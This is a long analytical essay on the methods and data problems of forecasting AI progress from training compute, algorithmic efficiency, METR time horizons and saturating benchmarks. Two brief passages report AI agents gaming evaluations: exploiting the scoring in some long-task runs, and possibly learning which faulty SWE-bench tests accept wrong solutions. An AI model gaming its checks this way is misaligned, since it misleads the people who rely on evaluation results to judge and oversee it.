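Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to its database of models, explains how its researchers estimate training compute that developers have not reported. If they know a model's size and the amount of training text, they calculate the number of operations. If they know the hardware, they multiply the chips' peak speed by the running time and by the share of peak speed achieved in large training runs, typically 30–50%. For example, OpenAI reported that its image model ImageGPT took about 2,500 chip-days on a known type of chip, which gives an estimate of 8.1 × 10²¹ FLOP.

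When researchers lack the information to calculate a model's training compute directly, they can estimate it from benchmark scores. They fit curves of score against compute using models whose compute is known, then use the curves to find the compute that corresponds to the new model's scores. When Epoch AI tested this method on models whose compute it already knew, the estimates were off by a factor of 2.2 on average.

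Epoch also grades its figures by how accurate it expects them to be. Nine times out of ten, a "confident" figure should be within a factor of 3 of the truth, a "likely" one within a factor of 10, and a "speculative" one within a factor of 31. If training compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold error is equivalent to about 17 months of growth.

Compute figures derived from benchmark scores can't be used to test how well compute predicts those scores, and Epoch tells users to exclude them from such analyses. That removes many of the most important models. In mid-2025, Epoch listed 33 models that had probably used at least 10²⁵ FLOP. Eight had no compute figure, and seven more, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, had figures derived mainly from benchmark scores.

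### How a forecast becomes circular

Suppose a benchmark score rises by 10 points for every tenfold increase in effective compute. One year's best model scores 40, and the next year's, trained with 4 times as much compute, scores 52. A 12-point gain requires 10^1.2, or about 16, times the effective compute. Training compute accounts for a factor of 4, so the forecaster concludes that algorithmic efficiency, A, also grew by a factor of about 4.

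This model fits both years perfectly only because the forecaster chose A to make it fit. If A and C keep growing at the same rates, it predicts another 12 points next year, the same as a straight line through the two scores.

A wrong value of C wouldn't change the forecast as long as compute kept growing at the same pace. If training compute had really grown by a factor of 8, the forecaster would have estimated that A had doubled and still predicted 12 points. But if compute only doubled next year, the forecast would be 9 points with A growing fourfold and 6 with A doubling.

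Two approaches avoid the circularity. A forecaster can estimate A from early models only and test the forecast on later ones, or researchers can measure A experimentally by training models with old and new methods side by side. Both approaches need good data on compute.

### An audit of the public data

In *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem*, Costa (2026) set out to forecast AI milestones but concluded that the public data did not allow it without strong assumptions. Costa instead audited the data for 62 AI systems, using evidence published up to 12 August 2026.

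| | Systems | With a compute estimate | With a METR time horizon | With both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed | 27 | 8 | 26 | 7 |
| Open-weight | 35 | 35 | 0 | 0 |
| All | 62 | 43 | 26 | 7 |

Nineteen closed systems in the sample have no compute estimate, including every closed release from 2026. That leaves seven systems for relating compute to time horizons, all closed and from a limited period. Costa fitted a line through them but warned that the fit could not separate the effect of compute from that of algorithms, data or test procedures.

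Researchers could fairly easily narrow the gap by running METR's tasks on the open-weight systems in the sample, all of which have compute estimates. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, did this for the Llama 3.1 models, though less carefully than METR usually does. But results from open models would not show how compute relates to performance in the closed systems that usually set the records.

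#### Joining old and new versions of a test

Costa also checked whether forecasters can join results from successive versions of a benchmark. Seven systems had time horizons measured on both versions of METR's task set. Each doubling of the time horizon on the old version corresponded to 1.2 doublings on the new one (95% interval 1.02 to 1.39). A trend that doubles every 200 days on the old version would therefore double about every 166 days on the new one, without any change in the systems.

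The relationship between scores on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro, depended on the scale. Among six systems tested on both, a one-point difference on MMLU corresponded to about 1.3 points on MMLU-Pro. After Costa converted the scores to a logistic scale, the ratio was 0.98, close to the 1 expected if MMLU-Pro were harder by a constant amount. With so few systems, the comparisons could reliably detect only distortions of about 25% or more. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion would take 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions.

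#### Few independent sources

Of the 71 quantitative results in the audit, 52 came from METR's time-horizon programme. The effective number of sources, which accounts for how unevenly the results are spread, is less than two. Any bias in METR's tasks or procedures would affect all 52 results, so they can't confirm one another.

However, the figure of 52 may exaggerate METR's dominance, because the audit includes horizons at both 50% and 80% success for each of 26 systems, which also makes 52. Counting each system once would reduce METR's share from 73% to about 58%.

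Costa worked alone and chose systems partly because they had the records needed for the planned forecast, so the percentages describe this sample and not all AI releases. Costa lists four known systems that the sample omits. The calculations linking test versions also treat the old scores as exact, although those scores have errors.

#### Comparison with other disclosure data

Epoch's mid-2025 list has a compute figure for 25 of 33 models, a much higher share than Costa found among closed systems. But Epoch's list is older and includes open models, and many of its figures come from benchmark scores or from guesses based on a developer's earlier models. The two sources are also not independent, since Costa took most compute values from Epoch.

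Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), which uses Epoch's data from February 2026, notes that US developers have not directly reported training compute in recent years. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the number of parameters or the amount of training data for several of their largest models, so outsiders can't calculate training compute from those figures either.

*The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, which scores developers annually, also found gaps in disclosure. The average score fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, though new criteria and newly included companies may explain some of the fall. Training compute was among the subjects on which companies disclosed least. Three separate reviews found that the gap is concentrated at the leading companies, but only Costa measured how few systems have both compute and capability data.

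### Estimates of algorithmic progress

The best-known estimate comes from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They analysed about 230 language models released from 2012 to 2023 and estimated that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved about every eight months. That is a reduction by a factor of 2.8 a year, and about 22,000 over the whole period.

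Ho and colleagues later made a similar estimate from the general capability scores in their Rosetta Stone model. They assumed

capability = k × ln(C) + b

where k is the effect of compute that they measured in the Llama models and b is the quality of the algorithms. With an average k of 0.168 and b rising by 0.297 a year among the best models, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

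The result depends heavily on k. The first two Llama generations give factors of 5 and 4, but Llama 3.1 gives 20. Its capability rose less with compute, so more of the progress is attributed to algorithms. Across all three, the range is from 1 (no progress) to 50. Ho and colleagues could not explain why Llama 3.1 was different.

Whitfill and colleagues used time horizons instead of capability scores. Within the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, a tenfold increase in compute multiplied the horizon by about 2.8. They calculated how much effective compute the growth in horizons would require, removed the part due to training compute and attributed the rest to algorithms. They estimated that algorithmic progress multiplied effective compute by 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval from about 2 to 37.

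In a rough version of the calculation, the estimate of algorithmic progress depends closely on the time-horizon trend it is supposed to explain. A horizon that doubles every seven months grows 3.3-fold a year, which takes about 14 times as much effective compute each year. If training compute grows fourfold a year, algorithms must supply the remaining factor of 3.4. With METR's faster doubling time of 131 days, algorithms must supply a factor of about 18. A forecaster who used either figure to predict time horizons would get back the trend used to calculate it.

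In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026) compared 809 models on MMLU-Pro and separated progress shared by all developers from the advantages of particular companies. Shared progress cut the compute needed for a given score by a factor of 7.5 between two periods centred about 20 months apart, or by a factor of about 3.5 a year.

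For *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025), Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues trained small models with old and new methods and extrapolated the differences to the scale of 2023 models.

| Source | Measure of performance | Yearly fall in compute needed | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Algorithmic progress in language models* | Loss, 2012–2023 | 2.8× | – |
| Ho and colleagues | General capability of the best models | 6× | 1× to 50× |
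| Whitfill and colleagues | Time horizon | 3.5× | 2× to 37× |
| Mertens and colleagues | MMLU-Pro, 2022–2025 | about 3.5× | – |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Loss in small experiments, extrapolated to 2023 | 2.1× | – |

The central estimates are closer together than their ranges suggest, but they don't measure the same thing. The two based on loss leave out most of the gains from post-training, which the others include. The rate is also unsettled in other reviews. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives a factor of 2 to 6 a year, while *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites estimates from 3 to 60.

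Whether the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of 3 or 60 each year matters for laws that apply above a compute threshold. To keep covering models of the same capability, a threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to about 10²⁴ after two years at the slower rate, and to about 3 × 10²¹ at the faster rate.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) models whether AI could accelerate AI research in a self-sustaining way without more compute or staff. The growth rate of algorithmic efficiency accounted for 45% of the uncertainty about the answer, more than the other five inputs combined. Tadepalli's central value for that rate is a factor of 2.5 a year, but the main estimate behind it measures the compute needed to run a model rather than to train it.

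#### Why forecasters can't mix estimates freely

An estimate of algorithmic progress, A, makes sense only with the relation between compute and performance that produced it. With Ho and colleagues' average k of 0.168, 60-fold algorithmic progress a year would raise capability by 0.69 units a year, more than the 0.55 units they observed from algorithms and compute together. A forecaster who takes A from one study and the benefit of compute from another can therefore get a growth rate that contradicts past data.

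Missing compute data causes a similar problem. Mertens and colleagues attribute 80–90% of the performance of the best models to their compute. In their data, compute rose almost 5,000-fold from Llama 2 70B to GPT-4.5. Llama 2 70B used about 8 × 10²³ FLOP, so GPT-4.5 would have used about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP. Epoch AI estimates from benchmark scores that it used 6.4 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 65 times less.

Mertens and colleagues' figure for the increase in compute corresponds to 2.9 units on the logistic scale they use, while Epoch's corresponds to 1.5. Using Epoch's figure would roughly halve the improvement they attribute to compute. OpenAI has not published the number that would show which figure is right.

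### Gains that grow with scale

A single multiplier is accurate only if a better algorithm saves the same share of compute for every model. Gundlach and colleagues tested this by training both transformers, the design behind today's language models, and LSTMs, an older design that transformers replaced after 2017. The transformer needed about 1/8 of the LSTM's compute to reach a fairly high loss, but only 1/29 to reach a lower loss, which takes a larger model.

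The advantage kept growing when the researchers extrapolated it. They estimate that, at 2023 compute levels, switching from LSTMs to early transformers reduced the compute needed by a factor of 352. A better balance between model size and training text, which developers adopted from 2022, reduced it by another factor of 3.7. All the other changes they counted added a combined factor of only 2.6. Together, these changes reduced the compute needed by a factor of about 3,360. The first two, whose savings depend on scale, account for 88% of that reduction in logarithmic terms.

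By contrast, *Algorithmic progress in language models* estimated that the transformer reduced compute needs by a factor of only 7, or about 20% of all progress on a logarithmic scale. It used published models of many sizes, whereas Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated from a controlled comparison. But their largest transformer had only 29 million parameters, so a small error in estimating how fast LSTMs improve with scale would change their result a lot. They also note that nobody has tuned large LSTMs as thoroughly as transformers.

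In one set of experiments, the compute savings from separate algorithmic improvements did not simply multiply. Multiplying the savings measured for each change alone gave a factor of 21.7, but combining the changes in one model reduced compute by a factor of 7.9.

#### What this does to the multiplier

If the advantage of transformers grows with scale, algorithmic efficiency will appear to rise even when nobody invents anything. Gundlach and colleagues work through a case in which developers keep using the same kind of transformer and increase compute 4.1-fold a year. Their algorithms seem to improve by 63% a year when compared with an LSTM, but not at all when compared with a slightly older transformer.

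The apparent 63% annual progress comes entirely from larger training runs. It implies that the advantage, A, grows roughly as C^0.35, where C is training compute. If compute only doubled each year, apparent progress would fall to about 27%, and if compute stopped growing, to zero. A forecaster who had fitted A against the date would still expect 63%.

A single multiplier for algorithmic progress is also misleading for small models. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that for a model trained with 10¹⁶ FLOP, a decade of better algorithms may have cut the compute needed by a factor of only about 20. Applying the multiplier of 3,360 from large models would overstate the reduction almost 170-fold.

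More recent data show large efficiency gains in small models. In Mertens and colleagues' sample, the compute of the smallest model from a major developer to score 15% on MMLU-Pro, after adjusting for guessing, fell 50-fold in about two years. With smaller developers included, it fell almost 8,000-fold. These results need not contradict those of Gundlach and colleagues, who stop at 2023 and leave out better training data and learning from stronger models, both of which can help small models a great deal. Together, the two studies suggest that A depends on the kind of improvement as well as on scale.

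Algorithmic efficiency differs between subjects and between models. Mertens and colleagues found that algorithmic progress shared across developers cut the compute needed by a factor of 11 on a hard maths benchmark, compared with 7.5 on MMLU-Pro. After adjusting for release date and developer, they found that models near the top of the efficiency range used compute 41 times as efficiently as those near the bottom.

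### Reinforcement learning, distillation and run-time compute

Since 2024, developers have increasingly improved models in ways that training compute figures measure poorly. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever worked. This takes compute, but Epoch's database lists the compute for fine-tuning separately from the main training figure. If a forecaster's training compute figure leaves out reinforcement learning, the resulting gains will look like better algorithms. The forecaster would then expect the gains to continue without more compute, when they may depend on using ever more of it.

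Distillation trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one. If a teacher model took 10²⁶ FLOP and a student trained with 10²⁴ FLOP does nearly as well, the student seems to use compute almost 100 times as efficiently. But a developer without the teacher would need both training runs. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate for this reason, but researchers can do this only when developers reveal how they trained a model.

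Compute spent at run time also breaks the link between training compute and scores, because the same trained model can score differently depending on how long it works on each question. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, at a much higher cost per answer. Epoch doesn't estimate the training compute of reasoning models from their scores, because it can't tell how much of a score comes from training and how much from run-time compute.

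It's better to treat run-time compute as a separate input, and measure how scores change as it increases, than to count the gain from reasoning as a one-off rise in A. A one-off rise would hide the extra compute that reasoning uses and suggest that the gain applies equally to every task. Costa recommends publishing curves of scores against run-time compute, with models compared at equal run-time budgets. Forecasters could then enter training and run-time compute separately in a structural chain, and avoid mistaking a larger run-time budget for a more capable model in a direct extrapolation.

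## Direct trend series: task horizons and benchmarks that reach their ceiling

Forecasters can avoid the gaps in the compute data by extrapolating a capability measure directly. The best-known such series is METR's time horizon, which has grown roughly exponentially since 2019.

### How METR estimates a time horizon

METR's task set from January 2026 has 228 tasks, none longer than 30 hours. METR sets the length of most tasks to the geometric mean of human experts' times on successful attempts. If one expert needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. METR had no usable times for 29% of the tasks, so it relies on an expert's estimate for those.

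Each AI agent then attempts every task several times. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) gives the curve for an agent's chance of success:

P(success) = σ(β × (ln h − ln t))

Here t is how long the task takes a human, h is the agent's 50% horizon, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR gives less weight to tasks from large groups of similar tasks. It repeats the fit on many random samples of the tasks to get a confidence interval.

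The same curve gives the horizon at an 80% success rate, which is h divided by 4^(1/β). For Claude Opus 4.6, h is roughly 12 hours and β is roughly 0.6, so the 80% horizon is only about 70 minutes.

The 50% and 80% horizons have grown at the same rate. They must do so if β, the slope of the curve relating success to log task length, is about the same for every agent, and METR found that a single shared β predicted results on held-out tasks best. Ududec (2025), in *Toy Models for Task-Horizon Scaling*, calls the equal growth rates a puzzle because reliable success seems much harder. With a shared β, a tenfold gap between the horizons means that the 80% horizon lags the 50% horizon by a constant 3.3 doublings.

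### How the start date changes the forecast

In March 2025, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* put the doubling time of task horizons at around seven months, based on models released since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives doubling times for three start dates. The table uses each doubling time to project forward from Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025 and had a horizon of 5 hours 20 minutes on the new tasks.

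| Trend fitted from | Doubling time | 40 hours (a working week) | 167 hours (a working month) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | June 2027 | July 2028 |
| 2023 | 131 days | December 2026 | September 2027 |
| 2024 | 89 days | August 2026 | February 2027 |

METR's update of November 2026 allows a rough check of these trends, though METR used a new set of tasks for it. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models such as OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the horizon is doubling every 3.6 months. GPT-6 Astra was in use by September 2026. If its 50% horizon is about 40 hours, the trend from 2024 predicted that horizon about a month too early, the trend from 2023 about three months too late and the trend from 2019 about nine months too late.

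Changing the set of tasks can change the trend by itself. When METR moved from its original 170 tasks to a set of 228, GPT-5's horizon rose by 55% and one GPT-4 version's fell by 57%. The doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the two fits covered mostly the same models. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* reports a current doubling time of 129 days on the 228 tasks, with an interval of 104 to 158.

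Forecasters cannot tell from the series alone which start date to use, so they look for a reason in the causes of progress, with mixed results. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, ryan_greenblatt (2025) had seen good arguments that much more reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress, perhaps an 8-hour horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 reached little more than two hours that month. *METR time horizons now 10x/year*, a forum post from early 2026, predicted that growth would slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of compute spending. The slowdown had not arrived by November, since a doubling time of 3.6 months is still tenfold growth a year.

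### Straight and bent lines

An exponential trend is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. There is a good argument that the line will eventually bend upwards, because an AI system that could do every task a person can would have an unlimited horizon.

Suppose the task horizon is 40 hours now and the next doubling takes 3.6 months. If every doubling takes that long, the horizon reaches 2,000 hours, about a year of work, in 20 months. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, it reaches that level in 16 months, and if each takes 20% less, in 13 months. If each takes 10% longer, it reaches that level in 26 months.

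Further ahead, the curves differ greatly. If each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before, infinitely many doublings fit into 36 months, or into 18 months if each takes 20% less.

In a forum discussion of *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, one of the paper's authors said it left out a forecast of this kind because nobody could choose between 10% and 20% without relying heavily on prior beliefs. Thomas Kwa of METR later gave the example of the AI Futures timelines model, in which the parameter that controls the bend can move the forecast date for AI being able to automate coding from 2028 to 2050. Moss (2026) came to the same view of the data in *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*.

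METR fits an exponential curve to the task horizon because it matched the results up to March 2025 much better than linear growth or a curve that reaches infinity on a set date. METR also rejects an S-shaped curve. The early part of such a curve looks exponential, so small changes in the data lead to very different estimates of where it will level off.

### Why percentage scores are hard to extend

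Benchmark scores have a known maximum, which makes an S-shaped curve easier to fit, but the fit is still poor at both ends. The logit of a score p, ln(p/(1 − p)), turns a logistic curve into a straight line.

Before a benchmark's scores reach the steep part of a logistic curve, a single question can move the curve's estimated midpoint by years. If the best score on a 100-question benchmark was 2% last year and is 4% today, a logistic curve through those points reaches 50% in about 4.5 years. With one more correct answer today, the curve would reach 50% in 3.1 years, and with one fewer, in 8.4 years.

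One point of accuracy equals 0.04 on the logit scale at 50% accuracy and about 0.34 at 97%. Random error in the score shrinks near the top, but not enough to offset this. On 100 questions, the standard error is 5 points at 50% and 1.7 points at 97%, which is 0.2 and almost 0.6 on the logit scale. The measured difference between two models near the top is therefore mostly noise.

Wrong answer keys make this worse by lowering the true ceiling. If 3% of the keys are wrong, a perfect model scores 97%, and a model that scores 96% has answered 99% of the valid questions correctly. Fitting a curve that levels off at 100% would make that model look much weaker than it is and predict further gains that cannot happen. In an extreme case that Kwa describes for time horizons, flawed tasks limit every agent to a 98% success rate, so the estimated 99% horizon is zero however capable the agent is.

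#### Three benchmarks that ran out of room

The best score on Tier 4 of FrontierMath, which contains the benchmark's hardest problems, was about 5% when Epoch AI launched the tier in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had solved, as QbitAI (2026) reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* A logistic curve through the two scores rises from 10% to 90% in about nine months. At launch, forecasters had no earlier Tier 4 scores to use to estimate the rate of progress, and the benchmark was useful for only a short time after they could estimate it.

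Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert questions from many disciplines, have risen more slowly towards the ceiling. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan et al., 2025) reported a best score of 8%. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (Anthropic, 2026) reports 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, but the model used tools, which probably account for some of the rise. A logistic curve through both scores reaches 90% by mid-2027. If a tenth of the answer keys were wrong and models never matched them, the same method would give 85% for that date, and the score would never reach 90%.

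SWE-bench Verified lost its value for a different reason. According to Epoch AI's page on the benchmark, OpenAI said in February 2026 that models had seen some of the problems during training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Yet the best score had reached 97% by September. Either few of the benchmark's tests are faulty, or models have learned which solutions the faulty ones accept. In the second case, the last points gained reflect familiarity with the benchmark more than programming skill, and a forecaster should not extrapolate from them.

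### The ceiling on time horizons

A time horizon can grow without limit in principle, but METR can only measure it with the tasks it has. In late 2025 METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 4 hours 49 minutes, with an interval from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes. The task set then had only 14 tasks of eight hours or more, so METR had little evidence about the task length at which the model would start to fail.

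METR raised that number to 31 in January, and the interval for Opus 4.5 narrowed to between about 3 and 12 hours. But by the time of METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026), the larger set was nearly saturated too. Cotra recounts that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 14 of 19 software tasks longer than eight hours at least some of the time. METR last added a model to its chart of the series in May, when it also posted the warning about values above 16 hours.

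With so few hard tasks, the estimate for a strong agent depends heavily on details of the analysis. METR's 12-hour figure for Opus 4.6 shows how:

- Agents sometimes fail very easy tasks. The logistic curve allows almost no such failures, so the fit becomes flatter and crosses 50% later. When METR changed every result on tasks under 15 minutes to a success, the horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, although the altered record was strictly better.
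- Other reasonable curves lower the estimate by up to 35%.
- Leaving out the tasks that METR has published reduces it to 7 hours 11 minutes, mainly because Opus 4.6 did very well on a handful of machine-learning problems.
- METR timed people on only 5 of the 31 longest tasks. Expert estimates are often off by a factor of two or more, and the tasks that look longest are likely to be overestimates. Correcting for this might lower the horizon by about 30%, but METR could not rule out anything from 0% to 60%.

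Metavert reports that reviewers judged at least 16% of the successful runs on tasks over eight hours to be illegitimate because the agents had exploited the scoring.

#### How much these errors matter for a forecast

An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed the data to include uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between experts would change the horizons by a factor of 2.3, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. At a doubling time of 129 days, a factor of 2.3 shifts the date at which the trend reaches a given horizon by about five months.

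Errors that affect only the newest models are more serious. If the horizon doubles every 131 days for two years and METR overestimates only the final value by a factor of two, the apparent doubling time falls to 111 days. Kwa relays a warning from a colleague, Tom Cunningham, that most of the longer tasks have no human timings, so a systematic error in estimating their length could distort the apparent acceleration in 2025. METR may also have used stronger experts on the harder tasks, a related problem that ErnestScribbler could not test.

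Together, these results support the long-run growth rate more strongly than the recent acceleration. A forecaster can use the series to estimate, to within about a year, when horizons will reach a month, but shouldn't treat the difference between doubling times of 130 and 90 days as well established.

### Does each doubling mean the same thing?

METR fits its curve on the assumption that every doubling of a task's length makes it harder for AI by the same amount. In October 2026, Fithian and a co-author tested this assumption on the 228 tasks. They estimated each task's difficulty from which of 26 AI systems solved it, then fitted a flexible curve relating difficulty to the time humans take.

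The curve is close to a straight line over most of its length but nearly flat from 2 to 30 minutes. In that range, the time a task takes people poorly predicts whether an AI system will solve it.

The researchers tested the new curve by repeatedly leaving out a fifth of the task families and predicting the results on them. The curve was more accurate than a version of METR's method on all 12 measures. Most of the gain came from systems with horizons between 2 and 15 minutes. The two methods gave nearly the same results for the strongest systems, so the study barely changes estimates of current horizons. The researchers do not dispute the exponential growth.

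METR's series may be a better record of general ability on software tasks than of task length. The researchers also estimated a general ability score for each system, without converting it to minutes. After rescaling, these scores matched METR's horizons almost perfectly (R² of 0.996), and more closely than the researchers' own corrected horizons did.

This complicates forecasting, because people want to know when AI will do a month of work, not when it will reach a certain ability score. The straight line may not continue for tasks longer than 30 hours. If month-long tasks are no harder than week-long ones, steady growth in ability will carry the horizon through that range very quickly, which will look like an acceleration. If they are much harder, the same growth will look like a plateau.

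Lewis (2026) takes the objection further in *General capability*, arguing that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, so any claim that progress is exponential depends on the scale used. That is right, but it matters less to a forecaster predicting a particular score or horizon than to one estimating how fast AI is improving in general.

### Possible remedies

#### New and longer tests

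A harder benchmark gives scores room to rise again, but it has no past scores to extrapolate from. *Interpreting the METR time horizons post* points out that nobody can forecast future AI systems' scores on benchmarks that do not exist yet. Running older models on the new benchmark is of limited help because most will score near zero.

METR measures tasks by how long they take humans, which lets it place new tasks on the same scale as old ones. Longer tasks take more work to time, because timing several experts on a week-long task requires several weeks of skilled work. Most of the human times in the November update are estimates.

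METR also added tasks that depend on judgement. In one, models designed new AI evaluations, none of which METR's staff considered useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Claude Opus 5.5 was "borderline above the bar" on this task, while models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". Two grades a year apart show a direction but are too coarse for fitting a trend, which illustrates the measurement problem named in the title of METR's update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026).

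#### Linked scales

The Epoch Capabilities Index can keep tracking progress after models reach the ceiling of any one of its benchmarks. But it needs some tests that the best models fail, and it measures only what its benchmarks measure. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them, including the two at the top of the index, met the standard the organisation expects of employees.

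*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compared task horizons on real work inside OpenAI and Google with horizons converted from the index. At 80% success, the converted horizons were 33 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 41 times Google's. Faisal gives the internal horizons as about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

The size of that gap depends on the 80% threshold. If a fifth of the real tasks were impossible for anyone, no agent could reach 80%, and its horizon would be close to zero for the same reason as with wrong answer keys. Naam discusses impossible tasks as one objection to the comparison, but they are unlikely to explain the whole gap, since real work is also less clearly defined and harder to check. A linked scale is still a good way to forecast benchmark results, but applying those forecasts to real work requires a separate conversion based on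 its own data.

#### Measures without a maximum

Some measures have no upper limit, so their scores don't bunch together near a ceiling. On RE-Bench, for example, an agent can exceed the human expert's score of 1. But the growth rate of such a measure depends on how it is defined. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* defines the horizon as the length of the longest task on which an AI system is more reliable than the people METR timed. By that definition, the horizon doubled every 1.9 months, compared with 6.8 months for METR's 50% horizon over the same period. The human figures are a weak basis for comparison because the participants had little incentive to finish long tasks.

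Of the three remedies, adding longer tasks extends the series most, because linked scales and unbounded measures also need tasks that are hard for the best models. Longer tasks are more useful to a forecaster if METR spends its limited budget timing people on some of the longest ones, because errors in those times affect the recent trend most.

### The same ceiling at the end of a compute chain

Forecasts that start from compute have the same problems if they end in the same benchmark. Wrong answer keys also lower the top of the chain's accuracy curve. Once models score 97%, the chain could forecast 98% or 99% for the next model whether or not it predicted that model's loss correctly. A backtest on that benchmark would therefore rate almost every method as accurate.

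The earlier steps of the chain still have some use after models reach the benchmark's ceiling. A forecaster can estimate how much effective compute developers will have in 2028, but needs a harder test to predict what models trained with it will be able to do. Whitfill and colleagues use compute to forecast METR's time horizon, so their forecast depends on the same few long tasks.

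## Conditional scenarios: what happens if compute growth changes

A curve fitted to time horizons by release date gives the same forecast for 2030 whatever happens to budgets, chip supplies or laws before then, because the date is its only input. If developers can't get more compute but keep improving their algorithms, the curve can't show how much of the growth will remain.

Lawmakers are already considering a change of this kind. In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (ABC News, *Sen. Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence, create Dept. of AI*, 2026). The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has set rules and a review process, according to their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. They also want the United States to seek international agreements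 and use export controls.

A forecaster must first decide which inputs a constraint on compute would change. A cap on the size of training runs would leave developers free to use their other chips for experiments. Export controls or a shortage of electricity would limit the total number of chips, and a shortage of money would limit both chips and hiring.

### A model of the time horizon under slower compute growth

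Whitfill and colleagues built a model for these questions in November 2025. It has two equations:

H = F(A × C)

growth rate of A ∝ E^λ / A^β

H is METR's 50% time horizon, C is training compute, and A is the multiplier for algorithmic progress, so A × C is effective compute. E is experimental compute, which developers use to test ideas before the final training run. The exponent λ sets how much extra experiments speed up progress, and β sets how much harder further improvements become as algorithms get better.

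The main result follows in three steps, with all growth rates measured on a logarithmic scale:

1. If experimental compute grows steadily, algorithmic progress settles at a steady rate too. That requires E^λ and A^β to grow equally fast, so A grows λ/β times as fast as E.
2. Compute and the time horizon have both grown at steady rates since 2019. A 1% rise in effective compute must therefore have raised the horizon by about the same percentage throughout. Call that percentage γ.
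3. If training and experimental compute grow at the same rate, then

growth of H = γ × (1 + λ/β) × growth of compute

Halving the growth rate of compute on a logarithmic scale therefore halves the growth rate of the horizon. If compute has grown fourfold a year, it would instead grow twofold a year. A horizon that doubled every seven months would then double every fourteen, growing 1.8-fold a year instead of 3.3-fold.

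Whitfill and colleagues put γ at about 0.45 and use an estimate of 0.95 for λ/β at OpenAI. With these values, slightly more than half of the horizon's growth comes directly from larger training runs and the rest from algorithms. If a law stopped training runs from growing but compute for experiments kept growing as before, the horizon would still double about every 14 months. If developers got no more chips for either use, the horizon would eventually stop growing.

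Public figures for training compute leave out much of the research compute that the forecasting model takes as input. *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending* (Denain and Wu, 2026) reports, based on evidence from two Chinese developers' stock market listings, that most of their research compute went to experiments, synthetic data and models they never released. Whitfill and colleagues therefore estimated OpenAI's total research compute from its tax filings and Epoch AI's data, and assumed that training and experiments kept constant shares of it.

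### The check on Llama and Qwen models

If the first equation is right, the logarithm of the time horizon should rise linearly with the logarithm of compute among models that share an algorithm, with the same slope in each model family. Whitfill and colleagues tested this on the Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 models, converting Qwen's benchmark scores into time horizons. They fitted one slope to all 30 data points but gave each combination of model family and benchmark its own starting level. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation left after accounting for those starting levels (R² = 0.906). Data exactly on parallel lines would have given 100%.

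The lines levelled off somewhat among the largest models. Meta trained every size of Llama 3.1 on the same text, so its largest model had much less text per parameter than its smallest. The researchers adjusted for this by replacing each model's compute with the least compute that could have reached the same predicted loss, which raised the R² to 0.949.

This is reasonable support for a constant γ over about four orders of magnitude of compute, but it provides no evidence for the second equation, because the algorithms stay fixed within each family. Almost half of the predicted slowdown depends on whether algorithmic progress slows when growth in experimental compute slows, and the researchers rely on theory for that link.

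### The projections and how they have aged

There are good reasons to expect slower compute growth. Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times* notes that larger projects take longer to plan and build. Investors are also likely to expand in stages, so they can see returns before committing more money.

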